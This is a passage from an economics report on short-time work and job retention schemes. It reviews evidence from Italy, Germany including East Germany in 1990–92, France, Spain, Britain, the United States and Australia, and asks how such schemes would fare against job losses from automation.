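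The scheme also reduced employment at firms that were not eligible for it, mainly because they hired fewer people. Across 611 local labour markets, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of workers on short time reduced employment at these firms by 0.94 per cent. Only about 0.03 jobs were lost elsewhere for each job saved. The same increase cut the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, by roughly 2 per cent.

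Giupponi and Landais estimated what would have happened without any scheme by fitting a model of the Italian labour market to these results. In the model, unemployment during the recession would have been 1.8 percentage points higher and productivity about 2 per cent higher. The effects on output roughly cancel, since fewer people would have worked but in more productive firms. In a slump as long as Italy's, then, the case for short-time work is mostly that it protects people from unemployment, since it does little for national income.

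Giupponi and Landais tested whether the scheme worked better where the slump was shorter by comparing industries and areas that recovered from 2010 onward with those that did not. Where the shock passed, more firms used the scheme and it saved more jobs, as theory predicts, but the differences are too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Switzerland and France

Two other studies, which Giupponi and Landais describe, also found that short-time work saved jobs after 2008. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler (2021) compared Swiss firms on the scheme with firms that had applied and been rejected. They found that the scheme raised employment and saved enough on unemployment benefits to cover its whole cost. Rejected firms are a useful comparison because they wanted the subsidy too. But if officials turned down the firms with the worst prospects, some of the difference in employment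 between the two groups would have appeared without any subsidy.

In France, Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux (2018) estimated the effects of short-time work using two influences on take-up that were unrelated to a firm's own troubles. The first was whether a firm was close to others that had used the scheme before the recession, since managers may learn about it from neighbours. The second was how quickly the local administration answered applications, which differed between départements. They found that short-time work led to large gains in employment.

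*The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work: From Saved Jobs to Windfall Effects* (2021), a later paper by the same three economists and N. Vieira, uses "windfall" to mean deadweight. Windfalls are most likely at a firm whose sales have fallen only a little. Such a firm has no reason to dismiss anyone, but if the subsidy is generous enough, it may still send people home early and let the state pay. This is the main argument for requiring a substantial loss of work before a firm can claim.

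### Germany's extra six months

These three studies compare firms on a scheme with firms outside it. The German evidence covers only whether paying benefits for longer saves more jobs.

In 2012 Germany limited short-time work to six months. Ursula von der Leyen, then labour minister, ruled out an extension as late as 25 November, but on 7 December she announced that the limit would double to 12 months, including for firms already on the scheme. A firm that had started in May had just used up its six months, while one that had started in July got another six that it could not have planned for. Brinkmann and colleagues compared firms that started before and after June, and used firms that started in 2011 to remove ordinary seasonal differences.

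A year after the claim began, the extension had changed the share of workers without a job by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point, so an effect much larger than 2 points in either direction is unlikely. Firms with the extension kept about 2.8 points more of their original staff, but the standard error is 3 points, so this could easily be due to chance. The results were similar for workers of different ages, education and pay.

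Wages did change, growing up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years at firms with the extension than at firms without it. Firms that ran out of support appear to have held down pay and kept their staff. Workers who later moved to another employer made up the lost growth, according to Fitzenberger and colleagues. The extra six months of subsidy therefore mostly raised wages at firms that would have kept their staff anyway, which is deadweight on a large scale.

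Brinkmann and colleagues also followed firms that used up their entitlement between 2009 and 2018. When the money stopped, more workers left each month, and almost all of the additional leavers went straight to another employer. The share entering unemployment rose by less than 0.4 percentage points, and it stayed flat even in the third of areas with the highest unemployment. Records of individual workers from 2020 and 2021 also show that people on short time were more likely to stay with their employer and correspondingly less likely to work somewhere else.

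Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that short-time work delayed these workers' moves to other firms. But workers who knew when the support would end may have spent the last months looking for a job, in which case the scheme gave them time to move without becoming unemployed. Either way, these workers had other jobs to move to, and a longer limit would not have protected them from unemployment.

The 2012 result comes from a mild slump. The German economy began a quick recovery in 2013, and Fitzenberger and colleagues accept that this limits what the study can show about a deeper slump. The study also measures only the effect of the second six months of support, and the first six may well have saved jobs.

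### Why Italy and Germany differ

Brinkmann and colleagues think the main reason for the different results is how easily firms can change wages. In Italy, unions and employers' organisations set minimum pay for whole industries, and these agreements cover almost all private-sector employees, including managers. A single firm can usually pay more but not less. In Italian records, contracted weekly hours also almost never change from one year to the next without short-time work. A firm with too little work therefore has few alternatives to dismissing people, and a subsidy for shorter hours makes a big difference.

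In Germany, more bargaining takes place inside the firm, and a works council can agree to lower pay in return for job security. If a firm can save a job this way, an extra six months of subsidy adds nothing to employment and mainly spares the workers a pay cut. Consistent with this, the extension did less to retain staff at firms that probably had works councils. When firms are grouped by industry, region and size, the groups with larger wage effects had smaller employment effects.

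In a simple model by Brinkmann and colleagues, the effect of longer short-time work on employment depends heavily on whether firms can cut pay. The shock lasts two periods, and some firms can use short-time work in both while others can use it only in the first. If firms and workers can always agree on a pay cut, longer support raises employment by about 1 percentage point. If 5 per cent of firms cannot cut pay in each period, the gain approaches 10 points. The model illustrates the mechanism but does not fit German data, so these numbers are not forecasts.

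Wage flexibility probably explains only part of the difference. The Italian study measures the effect of having a scheme, and the German one measures the effect of extending it, so the Italian effect should be larger even if the wage rules were identical. The Italian firms were also smaller, and their slump lasted much longer. The safest conclusion for a government choosing a time limit is that the first months of support matter most where wages and hours are rigid, and that longer support should require specific justification.

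### Making employers pay for long use

The usual remedy for weak firms and long claims is to charge the employer more. A government can require a co-payment, where the employer pays a share of the cost of idle hours during the claim, or use experience rating, where heavy users pay more in later years.

The charge has to be large enough to stop firms from claiming for workers they will never need again. Suppose one such worker has nothing to do and dismissing her would cost 9,600 euros. If one worker in ten resigns each year, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance in any month that she will resign and save the firm that cost. Waiting another month is therefore worth about 84 euros to the firm, and it will keep claiming for her if the scheme costs it less than that. In 2009 Italy capped the subsidy at about 1,065 euros a month and charged firms at most 4.5 per cent of it, or 48 euros. Under the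 standard German rules, an idle full-time worker on 4,000 euros a month costs the firm about 1,840 euros a month, so it has no reason to keep her on the scheme.

Firms must pay a high co-payment when they have least cash. The Italian results suggest that firms short of cash gain most from short-time work, and a charge at the start could drive them out. To reduce this problem, the co-payment can start low and rise after, say, six months, when a temporary slump ought to be ending. Experience rating also helps, because it delays the charge until the firm has recovered. However, a firm that goes bankrupt never pays, so experience rating has less effect on the firms with the worst prospects. Fitzenberger and colleagues stress that under experience rating, firms should know in advance that they will have to pay.

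There is little direct evidence for either remedy. German firms used short-time work less after their costs rose in the early 1990s, and much more in 2009, when the state refunded contributions. This suggests that firms respond to the cost, but it does not show whether a higher cost deters weak firms or the firms that the scheme could save. In 2015 Italy began to raise the fee with the number of subsidised hours, but Giupponi and Landais end their study in 2014 to exclude the effects of that reform. Fitzenberger and colleagues recommend both a larger employer's share for long claims and experience rating. They also favour training and help with changing jobs after about six months, but note that there is no valid evidence yet on how such provisions work.

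A government introducing a rising charge could apply it to some industries a year before others, deliberately creating the kind of comparison that Italy's registration codes made possible by accident.

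## Using short-time work when the jobs will not return

The usual case for short-time work assumes that orders will recover, but Germany once funded it on an enormous scale without making recovery a condition. On 1 July 1990, three months before reunification, East Germany adopted the West German currency and opened its market to western goods. Nearly every sector then lost jobs at once, so this is the closest precedent for fast automation across a whole economy.

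### East Germany after the currency union

The union treaty converted wages at one East German mark to one Deutsche Mark. East German producers had to cut their prices by almost half to find buyers, so labour costs about doubled relative to the price of their goods. East German customers also switched to western products. Industrial output fell by 35 per cent in July alone.

*East Germany In From the Cold* (Akerlof, Rose and colleagues, 1991) used the planning ministry's unpublished cost records to work out which industrial conglomerates could still cover their running costs, and found that these employed only 8 per cent of the workers. Burda and Hunt (2001) report that employment in East Germany fell by 35 per cent between 1989 and 1992, and industrial value added by more than 60 per cent.

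Ordinary short-time pay requires a temporary loss of work and an expectation that the jobs will survive. East Germany's new employment law, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1990), lifted both conditions until June 1991 for work lost to restructuring connected with the union with West Germany. A worker had to be available for other jobs, and her employer had to let her take one, but she could refuse an offer if her present job was certain to survive. The employer was also supposed to make training possible. Even people who had received notice could draw short-time pay until they found suitable work.

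The terms were generous. The state paid 63 or 68 per cent of lost net pay, and many wage agreements required employers to add another 22 per cent. Völkel (1997), in *Kurzarbeit in den neuen Bundesländern*, reports that the state also refunded all of the employer's health and pension contributions for short-time workers until mid-1991, and half for another year. More than 1.7 million people were on short time within three months. The number peaked in April 1991 at just over 2 million, about a quarter of everyone in work. These workers were losing more than half their hours on average.

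Short-time work appealed in large part because it was fast. A firm sent the employment office a list of names, the office approved the whole list without examining individual cases, and the firm paid the workers. Job creation schemes and training courses needed sponsors and teachers, and East Germany had few of either in 1990. Brenke and colleagues describe short-time work in this period as first aid against a social shock while the government prepared other programmes.

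The special rule was due to expire on 30 June 1991. The government extended it to the end of the year, but only in June, after many firms had sent out notices. The number of workers on short time fell by about 290,000 in July and another 160,000 in August. When the rule expired, it fell from about 1 million to 520,000 in January 1992. A government that intends to extend support therefore has to announce it before notice periods begin.

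### The programmes that took over

The European Commission's *Employment Observatory East Germany* (1995) gives half-yearly figures. Its table counts short-time workers by the hours they lost, so two people on half hours count as one.

| Thousands of people | End of 1990 | Mid-1991 | End of 1991 | Mid-1992 | End of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-time work (full-time equivalent) | 866 | 1,078 | 594 | 223 | 109 |
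| Job creation schemes | 20 | 148 | 390 | 402 | 355 |
| Full-time training | 45 | 170 | 310 | 442 | 434 |
| Early retirement | 460 | 521 | 705 | 806 | 834 |
| Registered unemployed | 642 | 843 | 1,038 | 1,123 | 1,101 |

At the end of 1991 the four programmes together covered the equivalent of 2 million people, about twice the number registered as unemployed. As short-time work shrank, the total stayed high because the other three programmes grew.

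Job creation schemes paid people to do temporary work in the public interest, such as environmental clean-up and social services, mostly for municipalities and associations. These jobs were not supposed to compete with private firms. Ketzmerick (2016), in *The Transformation of the East German Labour Market*, notes that participants had little chance to learn skills that private employers wanted. More than 1.1 million people joined training courses between January 1992 and July 1993, and he considers this adaptation of skills crucial to East Germany's recovery. But some of the new skills soon lost their value, because many people had trained for the building trades and the construction boom lasted only a few years.

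Early retirement had the most lasting side effect. About 900,000 people left work under rules that allowed them to retire from the age of 55. Firms lost whole age groups, so for roughly a decade hardly any of their remaining workers reached retirement age and few posts needed refilling. The large cohorts who left school from the mid-1990s found almost no openings. Between 1999 and 2008, more than half a million young East Germans moved west for training or work, some only temporarily.

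### What became of the short-time workers

Völkel used a regular survey to follow people who were on short time in March 1991, near its peak. In November 1991, 78 per cent of them had a job. In each of the next three Novembers the figure was 62 or 63 per cent, including a small number in job creation schemes. For women it was 48 to 53 per cent. By November 1994 about half of those in work were still with the same firm, or roughly three in ten of the original group.

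Ketzmerick writes that most short-time workers became long-term unemployed. That is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which no more than 18 per cent were unemployed at any of the four dates. Many of the others without jobs were on training courses or had retired early.

These figures describe what happened to the workers but don't show whether short-time work helped them. *Erwerbsbiographische Folgerisiken von Kurzarbeit und Arbeitslosigkeit* (Büchel and Pannenberg, 1992) came closer to an answer. It used a household survey to compare people who went on short time with people who became unemployed. The sample was 860 people who had full-time jobs in spring 1990 and then spent at least a month in either situation before April 1991. The two groups differed little in personal characteristics, so chance seems to have largely determined whether a firm put someone on short time or dismissed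 her.

The short-time workers moved back into full-time jobs about as often as the unemployed. They were less likely to end up in a worse job, but only because many returned to full hours at their old firm. Among people who changed employer, the two groups were equally likely to end up in a worse job. Büchel and Pannenberg conclude that the scheme made sense only where the firm had a long-term job to offer. Their data cover nine months and end before the largest wave of dismissals, so they can't show whether the extra time helped workers later.

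Ketzmerick thinks the extra time did harm because many industrial workers waited for their old firm to recover and missed openings in construction, trade and local government that had mostly gone by 1992. He contrasts them with farm workers, who he says lost their jobs sooner, went on short time comparatively rarely, and three years later were almost as likely to have work as anyone else. But farm workers used the scheme about as heavily as factory workers did, so something else probably explains why they found new work. Völkel counts an average of 238,000 people in farming, forestry and fishing on short time in 1991, and the Commission's figures put employment in farming and forestry at 469,000 in the middle of that year and 385,000 at the end.

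A shortage of vacancies was probably the main constraint. Völkel describes a study of former shipbuilding workers on the Baltic coast who spent the first half of 1992 on short time with no hours. By September 1994 about a third had jobs, a third were unemployed and 27 per cent were in training or job creation schemes. Only a fifth had never applied for a job, and about 40 per cent had applied between 6 and 50 times. Short-time workers had to be available for other jobs, but this rule made little difference because employment offices had so few to offer.

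### How far the precedent carries over

East Germany's most important similarity to a fast, economy-wide wave of automation is that jobs disappeared in so many sectors at once that dismissed workers had few places to go. But East German firms cut jobs because they lost their customers while pay was rising quickly. Industrial wages rose 42 per cent between early 1990 and October of that year, because unions wanted parity with the west and the managers of state-owned firms had little reason to resist. A firm that automates keeps its customers and lowers its costs, so it can afford to pay for notice, severance or training, and the argument for refunding its contributions is weaker.

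East Germans could also rely on western Germany, where taxpayers and social insurance contributors financed most of the programmes and employers had jobs to offer. About 390,000 people moved there in 1990, and by the mid-1990s around half a million more commuted. If AI removed the same kinds of work everywhere, workers would have no booming region nearby, and a government would have to fund its programmes from its own economy. That economy would probably be producing more than before, though, whereas East Germany's had shrunk by about 30 per cent.

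### A bonus that shrinks as wages catch up

Akerlof and colleagues proposed in June 1991 to spend the money on work instead. They argued that wages were far above what most workers could produce with outdated equipment, and that the gap would close as western capital and technology arrived. Until then, the state should pay part of the wage of every private-sector worker in the east, outside farming. They called the payment a self-eliminating flexible employment bonus and set it by a formula:

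bonus = k × w₀ × (w* − w) ÷ (w* − w₀)

Here w₀ is eastern pay when the scheme starts, w is eastern pay now, w* is western pay now, and k is the share of the initial wage that the state covers at the start. Suppose eastern pay starts at 1,000 marks a month, western pay stays at 2,500, and k is 75 per cent. The bonus starts at 750 marks, so the employer pays 250. When eastern pay reaches 1,750, halfway to the western level, the bonus is 375. It reaches zero when eastern pay equals western pay.

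The formula was meant to stop unions from using the subsidy to win higher pay. In the example, a 10 per cent pay rise, from 1,000 to 1,100 marks, cuts the bonus from 750 to 700, so the employer's cost rises by 60 per cent, from 250 to 400 marks. If the subsidy were always 75 per cent of the wage, the same rise would cost the employer only 25 marks, and unions would have a strong incentive to ask for more.

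Akerlof and colleagues argued that a subsidy this deep would largely pay for itself. When a typical worker moved from unemployment into a job, the state saved her benefit and gained taxes and contributions, together worth 79 per cent of her total labour cost. Any bonus below that level would therefore have saved the state money on every worker who would otherwise have been unemployed.

Some of the money would go to jobs that would have survived without it, but the state was unusually well placed to recover it through the sale price of firms. It owned most of them through the Treuhandanstalt, the agency in charge of selling them, and a buyer who expected a bonus for each worker would bid more. The table applies their method to the firms still in the agency's hands, with every sum as a share of those firms' total wage bill at the starting wage.

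| | 50 per cent bonus | 75 per cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at firms that can cover their running costs (8.2 per cent with no bonus) | 36.6 | 77.2 |
| Cost of the bonuses | 18.3 | 57.9 |
| Benefits saved, taxes and contributions gained | 22.5 | 54.6 |
| Higher sale value of the firms, per year | 11.2 | 32.0 |
| Net gain to the state | 15.4 | 28.7 |

The net gain was 11.9 billion Deutsche Marks a year for the smaller bonus and 22.3 billion for the larger. Bonuses for new jobs created by later investment would be less favourable, since the state could not recover them through a sale. A 75 per cent bonus would cost the state between about 1 and 16 per cent of the wages in such jobs, depending on how strongly investors responded.

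Akerlof and colleagues raised some of the objections themselves. The 79 per cent figure assumes that benefits would stay at their initial level indefinitely. Under the law at the time, the figure would have fallen to 54 per cent for a couple with two children after both parents had been unemployed for two years. Firms would have had a reason to move just across the old border to collect the bonus. Cheaper labour would not have brought back customers who preferred western goods, so some firms would still have had too little work. Unions had suggested their own wage subsidy but dropped it when they realised that profitable firms would receive it too.

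The German government did not adopt the bonus. It relied heavily on investment subsidies, which totalled 178 billion Deutsche Marks between 1990 and 1993. Akerlof and colleagues had warned that such subsidies favour plants with a lot of machinery and few workers. From 1993 the state did pay employers a subsidy equal to average unemployment support for certain work, mainly environmental clean-up, but this subsidy covered only about 110,000 people.

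The net result is worse for automation. Most governments do not own the firms that would receive the bonus, so the gain from higher sale values does not apply. Without it, the 50 per cent bonus still produces a net gain of 4 per cent of the wage bill, but the 75 per cent bonus produces a net loss of 3 per cent. With benefits at the lower level, the 50 per cent bonus also produces a net loss of about 3 per cent.

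Keeping the worker in case B in her job would also take a bonus of 75 per cent of her pay, or 3,000 a month, which is more than the 2,600 the state loses while she is unemployed. Her bonus would have to grow as the software got cheaper, whereas the East German bonus could shrink as the workers there became more productive.

### Germany's 24 months

The employment ministry defended the current 24-month limit, which dates from December 2024, by arguing that without it firms would lay off trained staff and then have to recruit and train replacements when work picked up. Fitzenberger and colleagues object that this assumes the shock is temporary. Output in the car, chemical, machinery and metal industries has been falling for years, even apart from the pandemic. Energy is expensive, and Chinese competitors have caught up. Their institute forecast that industry would lose 132,000 jobs in 2025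 and another 74,000 in 2026.

Evidence from long claims supports them. Firms on short-time work between 2009 and 2018 lost about 5 per cent of their staff during the claim. Those that left the scheme before the limit made up the loss within a year. The 6 per cent of firms that used up their entitlement kept shrinking after the subsidy ended. This suggests that an employer still claiming at the limit is more likely to be in case B than in case A. It doesn't prove that long support weakens firms, since weak firms need support for longer.

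Fitzenberger and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure what kind of shock it is until it is over. They would accept easier access to short-time work and lower employer costs for a limited period, say six months, for firms that take on training and restructuring. They also expect skilled workers who lose their jobs to find new ones quickly once the economy picks up, because Germany is short of skilled labour. That expectation is reasonable for machinists in the 2020s, but it would be much less safe if AI were removing office work across the economy. The argument for letting people go early would then be somewhat weaker.

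### Why so few short-time workers train

Almost everyone who writes about permanent job loss recommends that short-time workers use their idle hours for training, but few do. In the East German survey, about 80 per cent of short-time workers said they were not in any training. In 1994 and 1995, employment offices across Germany counted an average of fewer than 1,000 short-time workers in training, about 0.3 per cent of the total. In the summer and autumn of 2020, 5 per cent of short-time workers and 10 per cent of firms on the scheme used the time for training. From early 2022 to mid-2024, the state refunded part of the contributions of firms that trained their short-time workers, but few firms claimed the refund.

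Neither employers nor workers have much reason to start retraining during short-time work. An employer that hopes for new orders wants its staff available at short notice. The rules from 1994 reflected this by limiting courses during ordinary short-time work to six months and requiring that they could be interrupted at any time. Workers who expect to return to their old tasks see no need to learn new ones, and those who know they will not return may be unsure which trade to choose. In East Germany the state would fund only one course in three years, so many people put off choosing until they knew more.

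Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest making training a condition of support after about six months. Büchel and Pannenberg found that East Germans who took a course were more likely to return to full-time work. But people who sign up for courses are probably keener and more confident than those who don't, so a compulsory course would probably achieve less.

Germany has also tried to move short-time workers into other jobs. From 1993, they could draw support beyond six months only if they were available for other work and their employer agreed to let them go. Around the same time, the employment service in North Rhine-Westphalia let steelworkers on short time try out jobs in small craft firms, but fewer took part than it had hoped. Such measures can help only where other employers are hiring.

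### Whether automation qualifies

Germany's conditions for ordinary short-time pay exclude most job losses from automation. A change inside the firm counts as an economic cause only if general economic development brought it about, and hours lost purely because of how the firm organises its work do not count. An insurer whose software replaces a third of its clerks' hours cannot claim, whatever the cause, because the work will not return. A factory that halts a line for three months to install robots has a better chance, but it would have to show that market conditions made the change necessary.

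An official deciding on a claim sees only a drop in hours and the employer's explanation for it. If the insurer's sales have also fallen, it can give that as the reason. Völkel found signs of this in the 1990s, when Germany had separate short-time pay for firms in industries with severe structural problems. In western Germany only 1 to 6 per cent of short-time workers drew it, because firms mostly handled structural change through the ordinary scheme. Among the possible reasons she suggests are that structural change is hard to distinguish from a fall in demand and that ordinary support was available for a long time.

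The present version of the structural scheme, transfer short-time work, lasts at most 12 months, half as long as ordinary support under the extension, so an employer with a choice would still usually do better to call its problem temporary. Automation can clearly qualify for the transfer scheme, which covers staff cuts that follow from a major change in the business. The legal definition of such a change includes fundamentally new working methods and production processes.

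### Schemes built for permanent change

Germany, Spain and France have each tried to adapt short-time work to lasting change. In 2019 IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, proposed a "transformation short-time allowance". Firms undergoing structural change would have cut hours and used the time for training, and the state would have replaced part of the lost pay. The proposal did not become law in that form, but the qualification allowance that Germany introduced in April 2024 adopted the idea of paying for training time.

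| Scheme | Main conditions | Longest support |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification allowance (Germany, since 2024) | Structural change means that at least 20 per cent of staff need training (10 per cent in firms with fewer than 250); normally an agreement with the works council or union; courses of more than 120 hours, which the employer pays for | Length of the course |
| Transfer short-time work (Germany) | Permanent loss of work; affected staff move into a separate unit | 12 months |
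| RED mechanism for sectors in transition (Spain, since the 2021 labour reform) | The cabinet must activate it for a sector; the firm submits a retraining plan | One year, plus two extensions of six months |
| Long-term partial activity (France, 2020, with a new version in 2025) | Collective agreement with commitments on jobs and training; hours normally cut by no more than 40 per cent | At first 24 months within three years; 18 months within two years in the new version |

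The qualification allowance replaces 60 or 67 per cent of lost net pay, as short-time work does, but the worker trains instead of being idle. It suits an employer that has other work for the same people, such as an insurer that trains claims clerks to handle disputes. The worker must have the prospect of a lasting job with the same employer, so the scheme cannot help clerks whom the insurer no longer needs. It is too recent for anyone to have followed its participants for long.

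Transfer short-time work covers those clerks. They usually give up their old contract and join a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while they look for work or retrain. Under the scheme's predecessor, according to IAT, a German institute that studies work and technology, people were placed in separate units and usually worked no hours, and in western Germany the scheme served mostly as the first stage of early retirement. Workers using it that way had no interest in training. Deeke (2009) mentions one study of the transfer scheme's effects, part of the evaluation of Germany's labour market reforms of 2003 to 2005. The employment agency's databases did not record who had drawn short-time pay, so researchers who later looked at training during transfer short-time work could describe where people went but could not measure what the training had achieved.

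Spain's mechanism comes closest to what case B requires, because its retraining can prepare people for jobs outside their firm or sector. The government first activated it for travel agencies in 2022. Activating it sector by sector works when one or two industries are in trouble. If insurance, banking, media and software all cut jobs in the same year, the government would have to choose which workers to support, or open the scheme to all of them and lose the advantage of targeting.

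The French scheme is for firms whose activity has fallen for a long time but whose survival is not in doubt. It limits the cut in hours so that each worker keeps more than half of her job, which means firms cannot use it to keep people who have nothing to do. According to Fitzenberger and colleagues, France and Spain both did more than Germany to combine short-time work with training during the pandemic, and Spain also encouraged workers to move to other employers, but the effects have not been measured.

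A scheme like the French one could prevent dismissals even when the work is gone permanently, if enough staff leave each year. Suppose that software removes 19 per cent of a firm's work at once and 10 per cent of its staff leave each year. The firm could cut everyone's hours by 19 per cent and hire nobody. After one year, hours would be 10 per cent below full time, and after two years the firm would have 81 per cent of its original staff, all working full time.

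Relying on departures fails when the drop in work is large or few people leave. If software removed half the work, departures would need more than six and a half years to close the gap, which is longer than any of these schemes lasts. At a leaving rate of 6 per cent a year, even the 19 per cent drop would take more than three years. A subsidy that makes staying comfortable may lower the leaving rate further. Because the firm recruits nobody in the meantime, the burden falls on young people looking for work, as it did on East German school-leavers after the wave of early retirement.

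## Running a furlough for a whole economy

In May 2020, job retention schemes supported about 50 million jobs, some 25 times the number of East German workers on short time at the peak there. French firms had by then applied for support for more than half of the country's employees, and Italian and Swiss firms for over 40 per cent, as Aiyar and Dao report in *The Effectiveness of Job-Retention Schemes* (2021). Use was lower, because firms that were unsure of their orders often asked for more places than they needed. Even so, governments can put a large part of a workforce on public support within weeks. The cost per job saved varied enormously between countries, mostly because they had different rules on who could claim.

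### Four ways to pay employers

Britain had no short-time work scheme before the pandemic. Its Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme paid employers 80 per cent of the usual wage, up to £2,500 a month, for each employee who stopped working. At first it also covered the employer's social security and pension contributions. Employers did not have to show they had lost sales, but the worker had to be on the payroll by 19 March 2020, the day before the announcement. This rule stopped firms from inventing staff but left out some people who had just changed jobs. HMRC, the tax authority, already received payroll data from employers every payday, so it could check claims quickly. It opened applications on 20 April and paid 99 per cent of claims within six working days, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023).

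The American Paycheck Protection Program used banks to lend firms with fewer than 500 employees up to ten weeks of payroll costs. The government forgave the loan if the firm spent at least 60 per cent of it on payroll and kept staff numbers and wages near their earlier levels for two to six months. Firms only had to declare that the pandemic had substantially affected them. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, found that firms employing 94 per cent of the eligible workforce took a loan. Congress relaxed the conditions in June 2020, after most of the money had gone out, and the government has approved virtually every application for forgiveness.

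Australia's JobKeeper paid a flat A$1,500 a fortnight for each eligible worker, whether or not they were working. Employers paid their staff first, and the tax office began reimbursing employers in early May, about five weeks after the scheme was announced. To qualify, a business had to have lost, or expect to lose, 30 per cent of its turnover, or 50 per cent if its annual turnover was A$1 billion or more. The Australian Government's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023) reports that the scheme covered about 4 million workers, a third of those in work before the pandemic.

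Germany loosened its existing scheme, Kurzarbeit. It refunded all of the employer's social security contributions and let firms claim for up to 24 months. The replacement rate for a childless worker rose from 60 per cent to 70 per cent in the fourth month and 80 per cent in the seventh. The federal employment agency spent about 22.1 billion euros on the scheme in 2020. Aiyar and Dao estimate that without the expansion, the unemployment rate in the second quarter would have been 2.9 percentage points higher, with roughly 1.3 million more people unemployed.

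For Britain, Australia and Germany, the last row of this table is the total cost divided by the number of jobs saved. The Australian totals come from Horizon Group's summary of the official evaluation.

| | Britain | United States | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Any employer, for idle staff on the payroll by a cut-off date | Firms with under 500 staff that declared a need | Firms with an actual or expected 30 per cent fall in turnover | Firms that cut hours and pay |
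| Wait for first money | About a month | Weeks; most of it went out in April and May 2020 | About five weeks | Scheme already running |
| Take-up | 8.9 million jobs at the peak, 11.7 million in all | 94 per cent of the eligible workforce | About 4 million workers | Nearly 6 million workers at the peak |
| Cost | £70 billion | $800 billion, of which $510 billion in 2020 | A$88.8 billion | €22.1 billion in 2020 |
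| Estimated jobs saved | About 4 million | 2 to 3 million job-years | 300,000 to 800,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Cost per job saved | £17,500 | $169,000 to $258,000 per job-year, for the 2020 loans | A$111,000 to A$296,000 | €17,000 |

The British and German figures count jobs at risk at the worst moment, and many of those workers would have found other jobs within a year. HM Treasury and HMRC also model how employment would have recovered without the scheme. Adding up the quarterly shortfalls in their central scenario gives roughly 3 million job-years (one job for one year), at a cost of about £22,000 each.

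Britain and Germany paid less because they paid only for hours that people did not work, whereas an American firm could collect the loan even if all its staff were still working. The German figure somewhat understates the cost of saving jobs. *Germany and the United States in coronavirus distress* (Herzog-Stein, Nüß and colleagues, 2022) shows that the country also gave businesses grants and loans worth 1.6 per cent of GDP in 2020, and some of those grants presumably saved jobs too. Even including this aid, Germany spent a little over 2 per cent of GDP, while the American loans and a related tax credit came to 4.1 per cent.

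### How researchers estimate the jobs saved

As in research on Italy after 2008, Autor and colleagues used a comparison with those who had narrowly missed out on a scheme. They used payroll records to compare firms with 401 to 500 employees, which could generally get a loan, with firms of 501 to 600, which generally could not. Employment fell at the same rate in both groups until the loans began. A month later it had fallen about 4 per cent less at the smaller firms. The gap was under 2 per cent by July and had closed by September. Allowing for firms that did not take a loan, and assuming that the effect faded steadily to nothing by June 2021, they estimate that the loans saved 1.98 million job-years. Dividing $510 billion by that gives $258,000 per job-year.

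A firm with 500 staff can usually borrow more easily than a café, so this comparison may miss the largest effects. Autor and colleagues therefore also compared firms with fewer than 50 staff that got their loans early with similar firms that got theirs later. Five weeks after the loan, employment at the early firms was about 12 per cent higher than at firms still waiting. About two-thirds of the difference came from businesses that would otherwise have closed, at least temporarily. Including the small firms raises the total to about 3 million job-years and lowers the cost per job-year to $169,000.

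HM Treasury and HMRC based the British estimate on the payroll cut-off date, comparing people who had started new jobs in time to qualify for furlough with people who had started slightly too late. In May 2020 the first group was 2.4 percentage points more likely to be in work. In that group 25 per cent were on furlough, as were 18 per cent of the second group despite starting too late, so a 7-point difference in furlough produced a 2.4-point difference in employment. On that basis, about one furloughed worker in three would otherwise have been out of work. Applied to the nearly 10 million jobs furloughed by October 2020, this gives 3.4 million jobs saved. The same method adds 300,000 for the following winter.

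These are all recent recruits, whom employers tend to dismiss first, so one in three is probably too high for staff with ten years' service. A survey of what employers would have done without the money produced an estimate of 4.4 million jobs, but employers who received public money have some reason to say they needed it.

James Bishop and Iris Day, economists at Australia's central bank, used a similar gap in the JobKeeper rules. Casual workers qualified only if they had been with their employer for at least 12 months, so Bishop and Day compared those just above the line with those just below. They concluded that one in five workers who received JobKeeper, or at least 700,000 people, would otherwise have lost their jobs in the program's first four months.

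Aiyar and Dao instead compared German states. The lockdown did more damage in states with more hotels and shops, and states where more workers paid into social insurance could make more use of Kurzarbeit, since only those workers qualify. The paper estimates that Kurzarbeit lowered unemployment by amounts ranging from about 2 percentage points in Saxony-Anhalt to almost 4 in Hamburg. Comparing states can also capture jobs saved at firms outside the scheme because furloughed workers kept buying groceries. A comparison of neighbouring firms inside and outside the scheme would miss those jobs.

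### Why a saved job can cost several years' pay

Suppose the state pays an employer 6,000 for each of 100 workers over six months, which costs 600,000. If 20 of the workers would otherwise have lost their jobs, the state has paid 30,000 for each job saved, or five times the subsidy per worker. If only 5 would have lost their jobs, it has paid 120,000 for each job saved, or twenty times the subsidy.

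JobKeeper's first six months fit this arithmetic closely. Thirteen fortnights at A$1,500 come to A$19,500 per worker, and five times that is A$97,500. The government spent roughly A$70 billion in those months, or about A$100,000 for each of Bishop and Day's 700,000 jobs.

The length of time for which a job is saved matters as much. If the 700,000 jobs would have come back anyway after six months, the money bought half a year of each, and a job-year cost about A$200,000. If the jobs lasted for years because of the subsidy, the cost per year is much lower. In general:

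cost per job-year = subsidy per worker ÷ (share of jobs saved × years that each lasts)

The American figures are high because both terms in the bracket were small. The average job the loans saved paid $58,200 a year including benefits, so the 2 to 3 million job-years were worth $115 billion to $175 billion in pay, or 23 to 34 per cent of the $510 billion. The rest went to owners, shareholders, landlords and other creditors, and the richest fifth of households received 72 per cent of the total. *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, puts the cost of a job-year at 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings.

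Autor and colleagues nonetheless defend spending the money this way in spring 2020. The United States had no system that could track hours or sales at millions of small firms, and building one would have taken months, while firms that got their loans even slightly earlier kept more staff. In 2021 Congress limited second loans to firms that had lost a lot of revenue, and these loans had no discernible effect on employment, probably because the recovery was well under way. Including the $278 billion of 2021 loans raises the cost to between about $260,000 and $400,000 per job-year.

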